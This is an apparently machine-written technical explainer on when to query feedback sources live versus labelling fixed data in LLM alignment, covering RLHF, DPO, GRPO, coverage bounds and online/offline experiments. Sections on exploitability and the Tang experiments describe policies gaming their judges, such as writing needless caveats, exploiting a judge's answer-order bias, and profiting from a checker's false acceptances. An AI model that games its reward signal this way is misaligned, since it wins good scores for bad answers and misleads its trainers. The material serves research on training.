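# Choosing which feedback sources to query live and which to use only for labelling fixed data in alignment training

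## How feedback enters alignment training

Large language models first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, points out that predicting text from the internet is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers therefore add a later stage, alignment training, which uses judgements of the model's answers to change how it answers. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action. A feedback source is anything that judges the answers, such as a paid rater, a user, another language model or a program that checks results.

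Developers can have a feedback source label a fixed set of answers once and then train on the labels, or they can query it live during training, as the policy generates new answers and changes in response to each judgment. Many training runs do both, using different sources for each. The choice affects the cost of a run and which of a source's mistakes end up in the finished model.

### From one comparison to a training signal

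Feedback usually takes the form of a comparison between answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's verdicts on answers from many language models. In response to a prompt about who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that the reader should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice and not the reason for it, which may have been the correct name, the caveat or just the greater length.

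To learn from such choices, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score, the reward, and makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\succ$ means "beats". The reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, while an answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can show how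 much better one answer is than another, but Liu and colleagues note that they can't show how good either is in absolute terms.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its output layer with a layer that yields a single number. They then train it to maximize the probability of the raters' recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. The trained model can score answers that no rater has seen.

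Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

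The policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, $r_\phi$ is the reward model with its own parameters $\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has shifted from the reference model's. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for this shift. With $\beta=0.1$, an answer that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses about 0.23 from its reward.

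*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) says the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps answers close to those the reward model was trained on. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the penalty was also part of the task itself, because raters judged only the style of a passage and the penalty had to keep the text coherent.

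The average in this objective runs over answers that the policy itself writes. Every update therefore needs new answers, and a score for each.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes that need. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales, so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Nobody can compute that extra term in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference the term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small:

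$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ measures how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model does, the average runs over a dataset of prompts with labelled pairs of answers, and the other symbols are as before. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so $h_\theta$ is 0 for both answers and the formula gives each an even chance of winning. Training then makes the Ramaphosa answer more probable relative to the Zuma answer, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' values of $h_\theta$. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how both answers can therefore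 lose probability while the loss falls, as long as the rejected one loses more.

The DPO loss does not require the two answers to come from a particular source. Rafailov and colleagues presented it as a method for datasets collected in advance, but it also works on pairs the policy has just generated.

The last of the formulas belongs to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. The method samples a group of answers to one prompt, 64 of them in that work, and scores each against the rest:

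$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th answer, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the $i$-th answer more probable if its advantage $\hat{A}_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose a program gives 1 to a correct solution and 0 to a wrong one, and two solutions out of eight are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm used in most RLHF work, compares rewards with the estimates of a second network about the size of the policy. GRPO doesn't need that network. It keeps the KL penalty, but adds it to the loss instead of subtracting it from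 the reward.

When all the answers in a group score alike, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing. This happens often. In runs that mixed mathematics with general instructions, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, had to skip roughly half of the mathematics prompts in each batch, because the policy had solved them every time or never. (Their version of GRPO also leaves out the division by the standard deviation.)

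### What "online" and "offline" run together

Researchers define "online" and "offline" differently, so the same pipeline can correctly be called either. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had moved "entirely to the offline setting", meaning that they sent comparisons to their raters in large batches between rounds of training. Their policy still learned from a reward model that scored its new answers as it wrote them. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes that step as online, because the current policy writes the answers and something judges them immediately. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead bases the distinction on whether developers can keep collecting preference data.

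Three separate questions clear this up:

1. Which model wrote the answers that the policy learns from?
2. When did the judging happen, before training or during it?
3. Who gave the verdict, the original source or a reward model standing in for it?

An answer is on-policy if the current policy wrote it, and off-policy if another model or an older version of the policy did. Guo and colleagues observe that even a dataset the policy wrote just before training becomes off-policy after the first updates, because the policy has changed. Answers can also be off-policy to different degrees. Lanchantin and colleagues had a copy of the policy write the answers and refreshed the copy every $s$ updates. Training is online when $s=1$ and offline when the copy never changes. They call the settings in between, from 5 to 100 updates, semi-online.

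Feedback can arrive late and still apply to answers written by the current policy. Raters may spend a week judging answers that the policy wrote on Monday, and those answers are still on-policy when the verdicts arrive only if training has waited for them.

The identity of the judge is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a good reward model closely imitates the judge it learned from. Ziegler and colleagues trained a small policy directly on the output of a sentiment classifier, and another on a reward model that had learned from the classifier's choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices to learn from, the reward model produced a policy that did nearly as well. Human preferences are harder to copy than a classifier. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. Raters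 agreed with one another in about 73% of cases, so on familiar answers the models came close to the limit set by the raters' own disagreements. These figures do not cover the unfamiliar answers that a policy may write later.

Online training means training on the current policy's answers and judging them as training proceeds, whoever the judge is. The table sorts five common arrangements by the three questions.

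| Arrangement | Who wrote the answers | When the judging happens | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | The reference model or other models | Before training | The original source, usually people or an AI judge |
| Standard RLHF | The current policy | During training | A reward model that learned from people's earlier labels |
| DPO with a live AI judge | The current policy | During training | The AI judge itself |
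| Training in rounds | The current policy | During each round, with new labels from the source between rounds | A reward model, updated on the new labels |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | The current policy | During training | The checker itself |

Standard RLHF collects human feedback offline and queries a reward model online. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the reward model's dataset covered 33,000 prompts. Most of those answers came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The policy then trained on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model scored every answer. The contractors' mistakes could affect the policy only through the reward model, whose own errors affected the policy directly.

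Standard RLHF and DPO on a fixed dataset can start from the same human judgements. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) stress this point in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, because any advantage of the online method is puzzling if it receives no new human information during training. In their experiments, the online and offline methods use the same loss function, but the online method applies it to answers sampled from the model being trained, while the offline method applies it to answers from a fixed dataset.

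A live AI judge evaluates the policy's answers directly, without a reward model. In Guo and colleagues' method, the policy writes two answers at each step, a larger language model picks one, and the DPO loss updates the policy on that pair. A checker also judges answers directly, usually under GRPO, though GRPO does not require a checker. Some experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used a correctness rule only to label data for a reward model, which then scored the policy's new solutions, as in RLHF but with a rule replacing the human raters.

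Training in rounds queries the original feedback source again at intervals. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, train against a stand-in for expert judgement until true quality starts to fall, then pause to collect new expert verdicts and update the stand-in before resuming training. The stand-in goes out of date between rounds, whereas in semi-online training the model that writes the answers is out of date for a while.

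### The kinds of source

Sources differ in what they actually look at when they judge an answer.

- Human raters judge which answer seems better to them under written instructions. Experts do the same for work that others cannot assess, such as a research plan.
- AI judges compare or grade answers by criteria in a prompt. Guo and colleagues asked theirs to weigh a summary's coherence, accuracy and coverage; Constitutional AI, an earlier method from Anthropic, used such verdicts to train a reward model.
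- Reward models judge how far an answer has the features that their source tended to prefer.
- Detectors judge a single property. One example is Perspective API, which Ouyang and colleagues used to score the toxicity of finished models' answers, not to train them.
- Checkers judge whether a result passes a test. Math-Verify, the program in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, compares a final answer with a reference solution and accepts 1/2 where the reference has 2/4. It does not read the reasoning.
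- Users judge whether an answer served their own purpose. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) considers a model that starts from general preferences collected offline and then adapts to one user's scores as they arrive.

### Cost, delay, distribution shift and exploitability

Cost is the most obvious of four considerations in deciding whether to query a feedback source live. Live training needs a judgement on every answer the policy writes. Ziegler and colleagues' policy wrote two million answers during training, but they collected at most about 60,000 human comparisons for a task. Guo and colleagues dismiss live human feedback as "prohibitively expensive". In Ye and Benton's experiments, where a strong language model stood in for the expert, training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 graded answers. They treat direct training as an upper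 limit for comparison, out of reach with real experts.

A cheap feedback source can still be slow, and if the next update depends on its verdict, the hardware sits idle until the verdict arrives. Ziegler and colleagues gathered human labels during reinforcement learning and had to pause training whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Automatic judges shorten the delay but don't eliminate it. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* describes the usual cycle, in which generating, scoring and learning take turns, as effective but inefficient. It proposes letting the policy learn from earlier answers while it generates new ones, which is faster but means that the answers it learns from are slightly off-policy.

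Distribution shift is the gap between the answers that were labelled and the answers the policy now gives. Guo and colleagues distinguish a gap that exists at the outset, when another model wrote the dataset, from one that grows as training changes the policy. A reward model lets the policy learn from its own answers but closes neither gap, because the reward model was trained on older answers and has to judge text unlike anything in its training data. An AI judge or a checker was not trained on the policy's old answers, so it does not become outdated in this way, though it may still meet answers its designers did not anticipate.

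Exploitability is how easily a policy can get good verdicts for bad answers. A judge that overrates caveats like those in the South Africa example will mislabel some pairs in a fixed dataset, but the number of errors stays the same however long training lasts. When the same judge is queried live, it rewards needless caveats, so the policy writes more of them and the judge errs more and more often. GRPO can amplify this effect. If a checker wrongly accepts one solution in a group of eight wrong ones, that solution gets an advantage of about 2.65, more than either correct solution received in the earlier example. Two sources with the same average accuracy can therefore have very different effects in live training, depending on whether the policy can find and repeatedly exploit their mistakes.

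A fixed dataset limits this search, but quality can still fall. Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training on four public datasets, using a separate preference model as the measure of true quality. Under both methods, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model.

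## What a fixed dataset cannot teach the policy

A preference dataset contains only the answers someone collected, but training on it can change the probability of every answer the policy might give. The probabilities for one prompt add up to one, so when the answers in the dataset lose probability, the policy gives answers outside it more often, and the dataset has no labels for those.

### An answer that no one judged

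Suppose a model can give only three answers to the prompt about the president of South Africa. The reference model gives "Cyril Ramaphosa" 50% of the time, "Jacob Zuma" 40% and "Thabo Mbeki" 10%. In the dataset, raters prefer Ramaphosa to Zuma. Mbeki, another former president, never appears. The table compares the reference model with three policies that have a lower DPO loss at $\beta=0.1$.

| | Ramaphosa | Zuma | Mbeki | DPO loss | KL divergence |
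|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 81% | 9% | 10% | 0.599 | 0.26 |
| Policy 2 | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.599 | 0.65 |
| Policy 3 | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.599 | 1.79 |

All three policies make Ramaphosa nine times as probable as Zuma. The loss depends only on that ratio, so it falls by the same amount even when 90% of the probability ends up on Mbeki. The KL penalty in RLHF would be about seven times as large for policy 3 as for policy 1. But a real language model has too many possible answers for developers to compute the divergence exactly, so they estimate it from answers the policy generates during training, which DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't produce.

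*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports a similar effect in an experiment on small networks, with eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar errors on missing answers, but PPO's explicit KL penalty reduced their effect on the policy.

The policy that training produces depends on how the network represents the answers, because an update for one answer also affects others. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single DPO step on one pair made answers similar in meaning to the preferred one more likely and barely changed unrelated answers. With many pairs, these side effects interfered with one another.

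Training on fixed preference pairs can even teach the opposite of what was intended. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, OLMo-1B, on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. They argue that an update raises the probability of words that lie along the difference between the two answers' internal representations. When the answers are nearly alike, that difference leaves out most of what they have in common, and it can point towards a word with the opposite meaning. The same thing happened on a larger scale when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose answers had the most similar representations prevented this drop.

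Collecting the pairs from the policy itself does not fully solve the problem, because Razin and colleagues' analysis covers such pairs too. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers declined steadily during DPO training, and likewise attributes the problem partly to the loss.

Live training can correct the error. Half of the pairs that policy 2 writes compare Mbeki with one of the other names. A live judge can reject Mbeki in those pairs, and the next update then makes the policy less likely to answer Mbeki.

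### Coverage

Coverage describes how well a dataset represents the answers that a policy might come to give. Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, study datasets whose answers come from the reference model. It covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

In the example, a policy that always answers "Mbeki" has a ratio of 10, because the reference model gives that answer 10% of the time. No other policy has a higher ratio. If the reference model never answered "Mbeki", the ratio would be infinite.

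Global coverage means that one constant, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, works for every possible policy. Local coverage asks for a constant, $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$, that works only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while RLHF can manage with local coverage:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}}}\big)\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}}\big)$$

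Here $J$ is the RLHF objective computed with the true reward, and $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises it. Each $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers, and $O$ hides constant factors. For DPO, the learned reward is the one that the policy implies. The coverage constant limits how much larger the error can be on the policy's answers than on the reference model's.

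They construct a case like the one above to show that DPO can fail without global coverage. Suppose the reference model never says Mbeki, and DPO learns rewards for Ramaphosa and Zuma that are too low by the same small amount. The error cancels in every comparison, so the loss is still at its minimum. But the policy's probabilities for the two names now add up to less than one, and Mbeki receives the rest. With $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.05 gives Mbeki 39% of the probability. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, so the objective is minus infinity.

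RLHF avoids this problem if the reward model's scores are bounded. Its final policy must do at least as well on the training objective as the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero. If all scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the policy can gain at most $2R'$ in reward, so its KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$. This limit can be loose. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ it is 20, while even policy 3 in the table has a divergence below 2. Song and colleagues note that a policy within the limit can still make some answers exponentially more probable than the reference model does, so they have to assume that $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is reasonably small.

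Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, doubt that DPO would reach the policy in this proof. Their example shows that DPO can fail even with perfect coverage. The reference model gives answers A, B and C equally often, and their true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has only one adjustable parameter, and increasing it makes A more likely and B less likely. If nearly all the labelled pairs compare A with C, DPO increases the parameter to fit them. With $\beta=1$, the probability of B, the best answer, falls from 33% to 9%. DPO's result can therefore depend on how often the dataset compares each pair, as well as on which answers it includes.

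Moving probability away from the labelled answers is sometimes correct. If the best answer is missing from the data, it can gain probability only if other answers lose some. Song and colleagues show that DPO can correctly shift probability to the missing answer when it shares enough features with the labelled ones.

Song and colleagues also test whether sampling from the policy helps without any new labels. Their method, HyPO, applies the DPO loss to the fixed dataset and uses new, unlabelled answers from the policy to estimate the KL penalty. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Developers can therefore get part of the benefit of online training without querying any feedback source. HyPO still did worse than PPO, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that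 coverage may not explain the whole advantage of online RLHF.

Coverage can also improve during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO in rounds, with the latest policy generating each new batch of pairs. If the first batch is large enough, it brings the policy closer to the ideal one, and the next batch contains more of the answers that matter. To bring the policy's parameters within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal, training on the reference model's answers alone needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. Training in rounds needs about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$. Here $C$ is a related measure of coverage and $R$ bounds the initial distance from the ideal. With $C=1{,}000$, $R=7$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants, that is 100,000 comparisons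 against about 5,000. Kim and colleagues also prove that two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from a fixed set of answers designed in advance to be as informative as possible.

### Why a reward model can help without new labels

Standard RLHF collects no new human judgements during training, so its advantage over DPO needs another explanation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that converting human comparisons into a reward model can only lose information about what people prefer, and that sampling from the policy can't create any. It also proves that if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions, RLHF and DPO have the same solution under ideal optimisation.

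*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* found a gap in practice between online and offline DPO, using the same data, starting model, loss and settings for both. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a pair for DPO. The policy wrote all the summaries in one batch before the update, so this was a single round. GPT-4o then compared the finished policies' summaries with human ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate was 49.7% for offline DPO and 52.2% after a second pass through the data. One round of online DPO reached 56.1% from the original starting model and 59.3% from the offline DPO model. An online round also improved the fit to the human preference data, with the KL penalty included, so the gain wasn't just an artifact of GPT-4o's judgments.

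Tang and colleagues attribute the advantage of online methods to on-policy sampling itself. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why such sampling helps when the new labels come from a reward model trained on the old data. They also tested whether extra samples make optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of examples by adding prompts raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%. They say that better coverage and control of the KL divergence may contribute but can't fully explain the gap between online and offline methods, since it appeared even when both used the same form of regularisation.

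Their preferred explanation is that judging can be easier to learn than generating. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy has to choose each token (a word or part of one) in light of everything that might follow it. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a limited dataset may be enough to train a good reward model before it is enough to train a good policy. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are best under some simple reward, a much smaller set than all the policies the network could represent.

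Several results fit this account. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, reward models fitted held-out human choices better than the rewards implied by DPO policies of the same size. For the smaller model, the likelihoods were 0.593 for the reward model and 0.526 for the DPO policy. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as a reward model of the policy's size.

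The account also implies that the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two tasks. The first was writing two-word summaries, which requires little planning. A round of online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second task scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one hidden from the model. Judging well would require access to the hidden summary, which would also make writing a good one trivial. Online DPO brought no improvement on this task (0.352, against 0.354 for offline DPO).

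Both tests came out as predicted, but other explanations predict the same results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. A reward model without access to the hidden summary predicts ROUGE-L poorly, so training against it should bring little benefit whatever the reason for the usual gap.

### When each method wins

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study cases where the models can't represent the right solution. A class of reward models is misspecified if none of its members matches the true reward, and a class of policies is misspecified if it leaves out the ideal policy. The table gives their results for unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Their online DPO uses labels based on the true reward for the policy's new answers, whereas Swamy and colleagues'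 version used a learned reward model.

| Reward class | Policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the true reward | Contains the ideal policy | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| Contains the true reward | Misspecified | RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better; online DPO can't always close the gap |
| Misspecified | Contains the ideal policy | DPO does at least as well as RLHF and sometimes better |
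| Misspecified | Misspecified, and able to express the same rewards | RLHF and offline DPO do equally well; online DPO can beat both |
| Misspecified | Misspecified, and able to express more or fewer rewards | RLHF or DPO can win |

RLHF does better in the second row because it learns the true reward and then finds the best available policy, while none of the policies available to DPO can fit the comparisons. In the third row, RLHF optimises a wrong reward, which DPO avoids. In the fourth, no available model can be right about every answer. Online DPO has an advantage there because its data comes from the current policy, so it can fit the answers the policy actually gives at the expense of others.

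The choice of method also matters when data is scarce. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. A reward model can use this simplicity to keep its error to at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ after $n$ comparisons. DPO's error is at least about $d/n$, because the policy has to learn a more complicated function that also depends on the reference model. With $k=10$, $d=10{,}000$ and $n=100{,}000$, these bounds are 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants. With ten million comparisons, they no longer guarantee an advantage for the reward model.

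The paper tests these predictions on GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, using another model's scores as the true reward. Some layers of the policy or the reward model were frozen to weaken it. RLHF did better when only the policy was weakened, and DPO did better when only the reward model was. When both were weak, RLHF did worse, which the paper attributes to an especially weak reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models learned more from small samples than DPO did.

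### How accurate the live signal has to be

The arguments for online training rely on a good live signal. Kim and colleagues assume that the source labels every new pair according to the true preferences, and they say that the policy would otherwise converge to the source's preferences. Shi and colleagues' online DPO also has access to the true preferences, and in their second case RLHF is guaranteed an advantage only if the reward model has learned the true reward. Song and colleagues allow errors but assume they are small on average over the reference model's answers. How far the policy can exploit errors on other answers depends on the coverage constant. Swamy and colleagues' experiments do show gains from an imperfect reward model, but only for one round of training.

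In the South Africa example, suppose a live source gives Ramaphosa a reward of 1 and Zuma and Mbeki 0. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective outputs Mbeki about once in 110,000 answers. If the source wrongly gives Mbeki 1.3, the optimal policy outputs Mbeki 80% of the time. The live signal here directly rewards the wrong answer, whereas offline DPO could raise Mbeki's probability only as a side effect of training on the other two names.

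## Experiments comparing offline, semi-online and online training

Theory does not establish how large the advantage of online training is in practice, or how recent the policy's answers have to be. Researchers have measured both, mostly on models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Most of these experiments used the same feedback source throughout, so their results also depend on how good that source was.

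### One dataset used in two ways

In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a comparison that many later studies start from. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and treated its choices as the truth. They used this gold model to relabel four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and users' side-by-side comparisons of chatbots from the website Chatbot Arena.

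The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, a second preference model learned from the same pairs and then judged new answers as the policy wrote them. This live judge and both policies had 770 million parameters. Both policies used IPO, a loss closely related to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2\Big]$$

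Here $h_\theta$ has the same meaning as in the DPO loss. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' values widens, while the IPO loss is lowest when the gap is exactly $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$, the target gap is 5. At that gap, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's is about 150 times its starting value.

Online training needs more computation, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model instead of equal computation. The gold model judged each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts against those of a fixed, strong policy that had trained online on the gold model's judgements. The online policies generally won more often at a given divergence, and their best win rate was higher on all four tasks, with the largest advantages on summarisation and helpfulness. The offline method had the benefit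 of a search over learning rates, penalties and training lengths, while the online method used a single setting. Because the comparison ignores the resources needed to write and judge new answers, it can't show which method gives better results for the resources it uses.

The live judge agreed with the gold model on only about 70% to 90% of its training pairs, depending on the task, and its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from that data. It was also biased by the order of the two answers, which the policy easily exploited until Tang and colleagues ran the judge on every pair in both orders. Online training still did better than offline training despite these errors, although the judge was imitating another neural network, which may be easier than imitating people.

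### Five explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible reasons for the online advantage.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in random order | Mostly rejected: little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The answers in the fixed dataset are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy and labelled by the gold model | Rejected: the result was only slightly better than the starting model |
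| The live judge classifies pairs better than an offline policy does | Compare their accuracy, then check whether more accurate policies write better answers | Half supported: the judge was more accurate, but a policy's accuracy did not predict its win rate |
| The gap comes from losses that contrast two answers | Train only on the better answer in each pair | Rejected on most tasks: the gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
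| Larger policies close the gap | Repeat the comparison with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Rejected: the gap shrank only slowly |

In the first test, an online run of 4,000 updates produced 128,000 judged pairs. Training offline on those pairs in their original order repeats every update of the online run. Training on them in random order lost most of the advantage, so a pair seems to be most useful for training a policy close to the one that generated it. The two policies don't have to match exactly, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

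Two other results make it less certain that coverage can be ruled out as an explanation. When the policy trained only on the better answer in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, the shuffled data also closed much of the gap with online training on two of the three tasks tested. Coverage may therefore matter more for other losses and larger models than the main experiment suggests.

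Offline training did better when the data came from close to the starting policy. Pairing an answer from the starting model with one from a policy 800 updates into online training worked better than pairing answers from policies at 800 and 4,000 updates. The closer pairs recovered part of the performance that offline training had lost with answers from later policies, but they didn't clearly beat the original dataset. That dataset was already close to the starting model, which had first been trained to imitate its answers.

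### How recent the answers have to be

Lanchantin and colleagues tested how much delay DPO tolerates by varying how often they refreshed the copy of the policy that generates the answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of task.

For mathematics, Math-Verify checked the answers, and each DPO pair consisted of a random correct answer and a random incorrect one. The prompts for open-ended requests were 1,000 that users had written to ChatGPT. Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model, scored the policy's answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair. GPT-4o then judged the finished models on open-ended requests from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which reports a length-corrected win rate.

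| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
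| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, refreshing the copy every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. The online and semi-online scores on Math500 differed by less than two points, and each had a standard error of a little over one point. Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on Math500, while online DPO gained 11.3. The gap was larger on AlpacaEval, where offline DPO gained 7.4 points and online DPO gained 30.8.

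Semi-online DPO also came close to online DPO on most open-ended results. The exception was Arena-Hard, where it scored seven points lower when refreshed every 10 updates, though the gap was less than a point with an older version of GPT-4 as the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 updates too unstable for this task, where 32 updates made a full pass through the prompts.

The reference model also affected stability. In some runs, it was refreshed together with the copy that writes the answers. When it stayed fixed during online training on mathematics, the policy's answers could collapse to very short ones, and its reward on validation problems fell.

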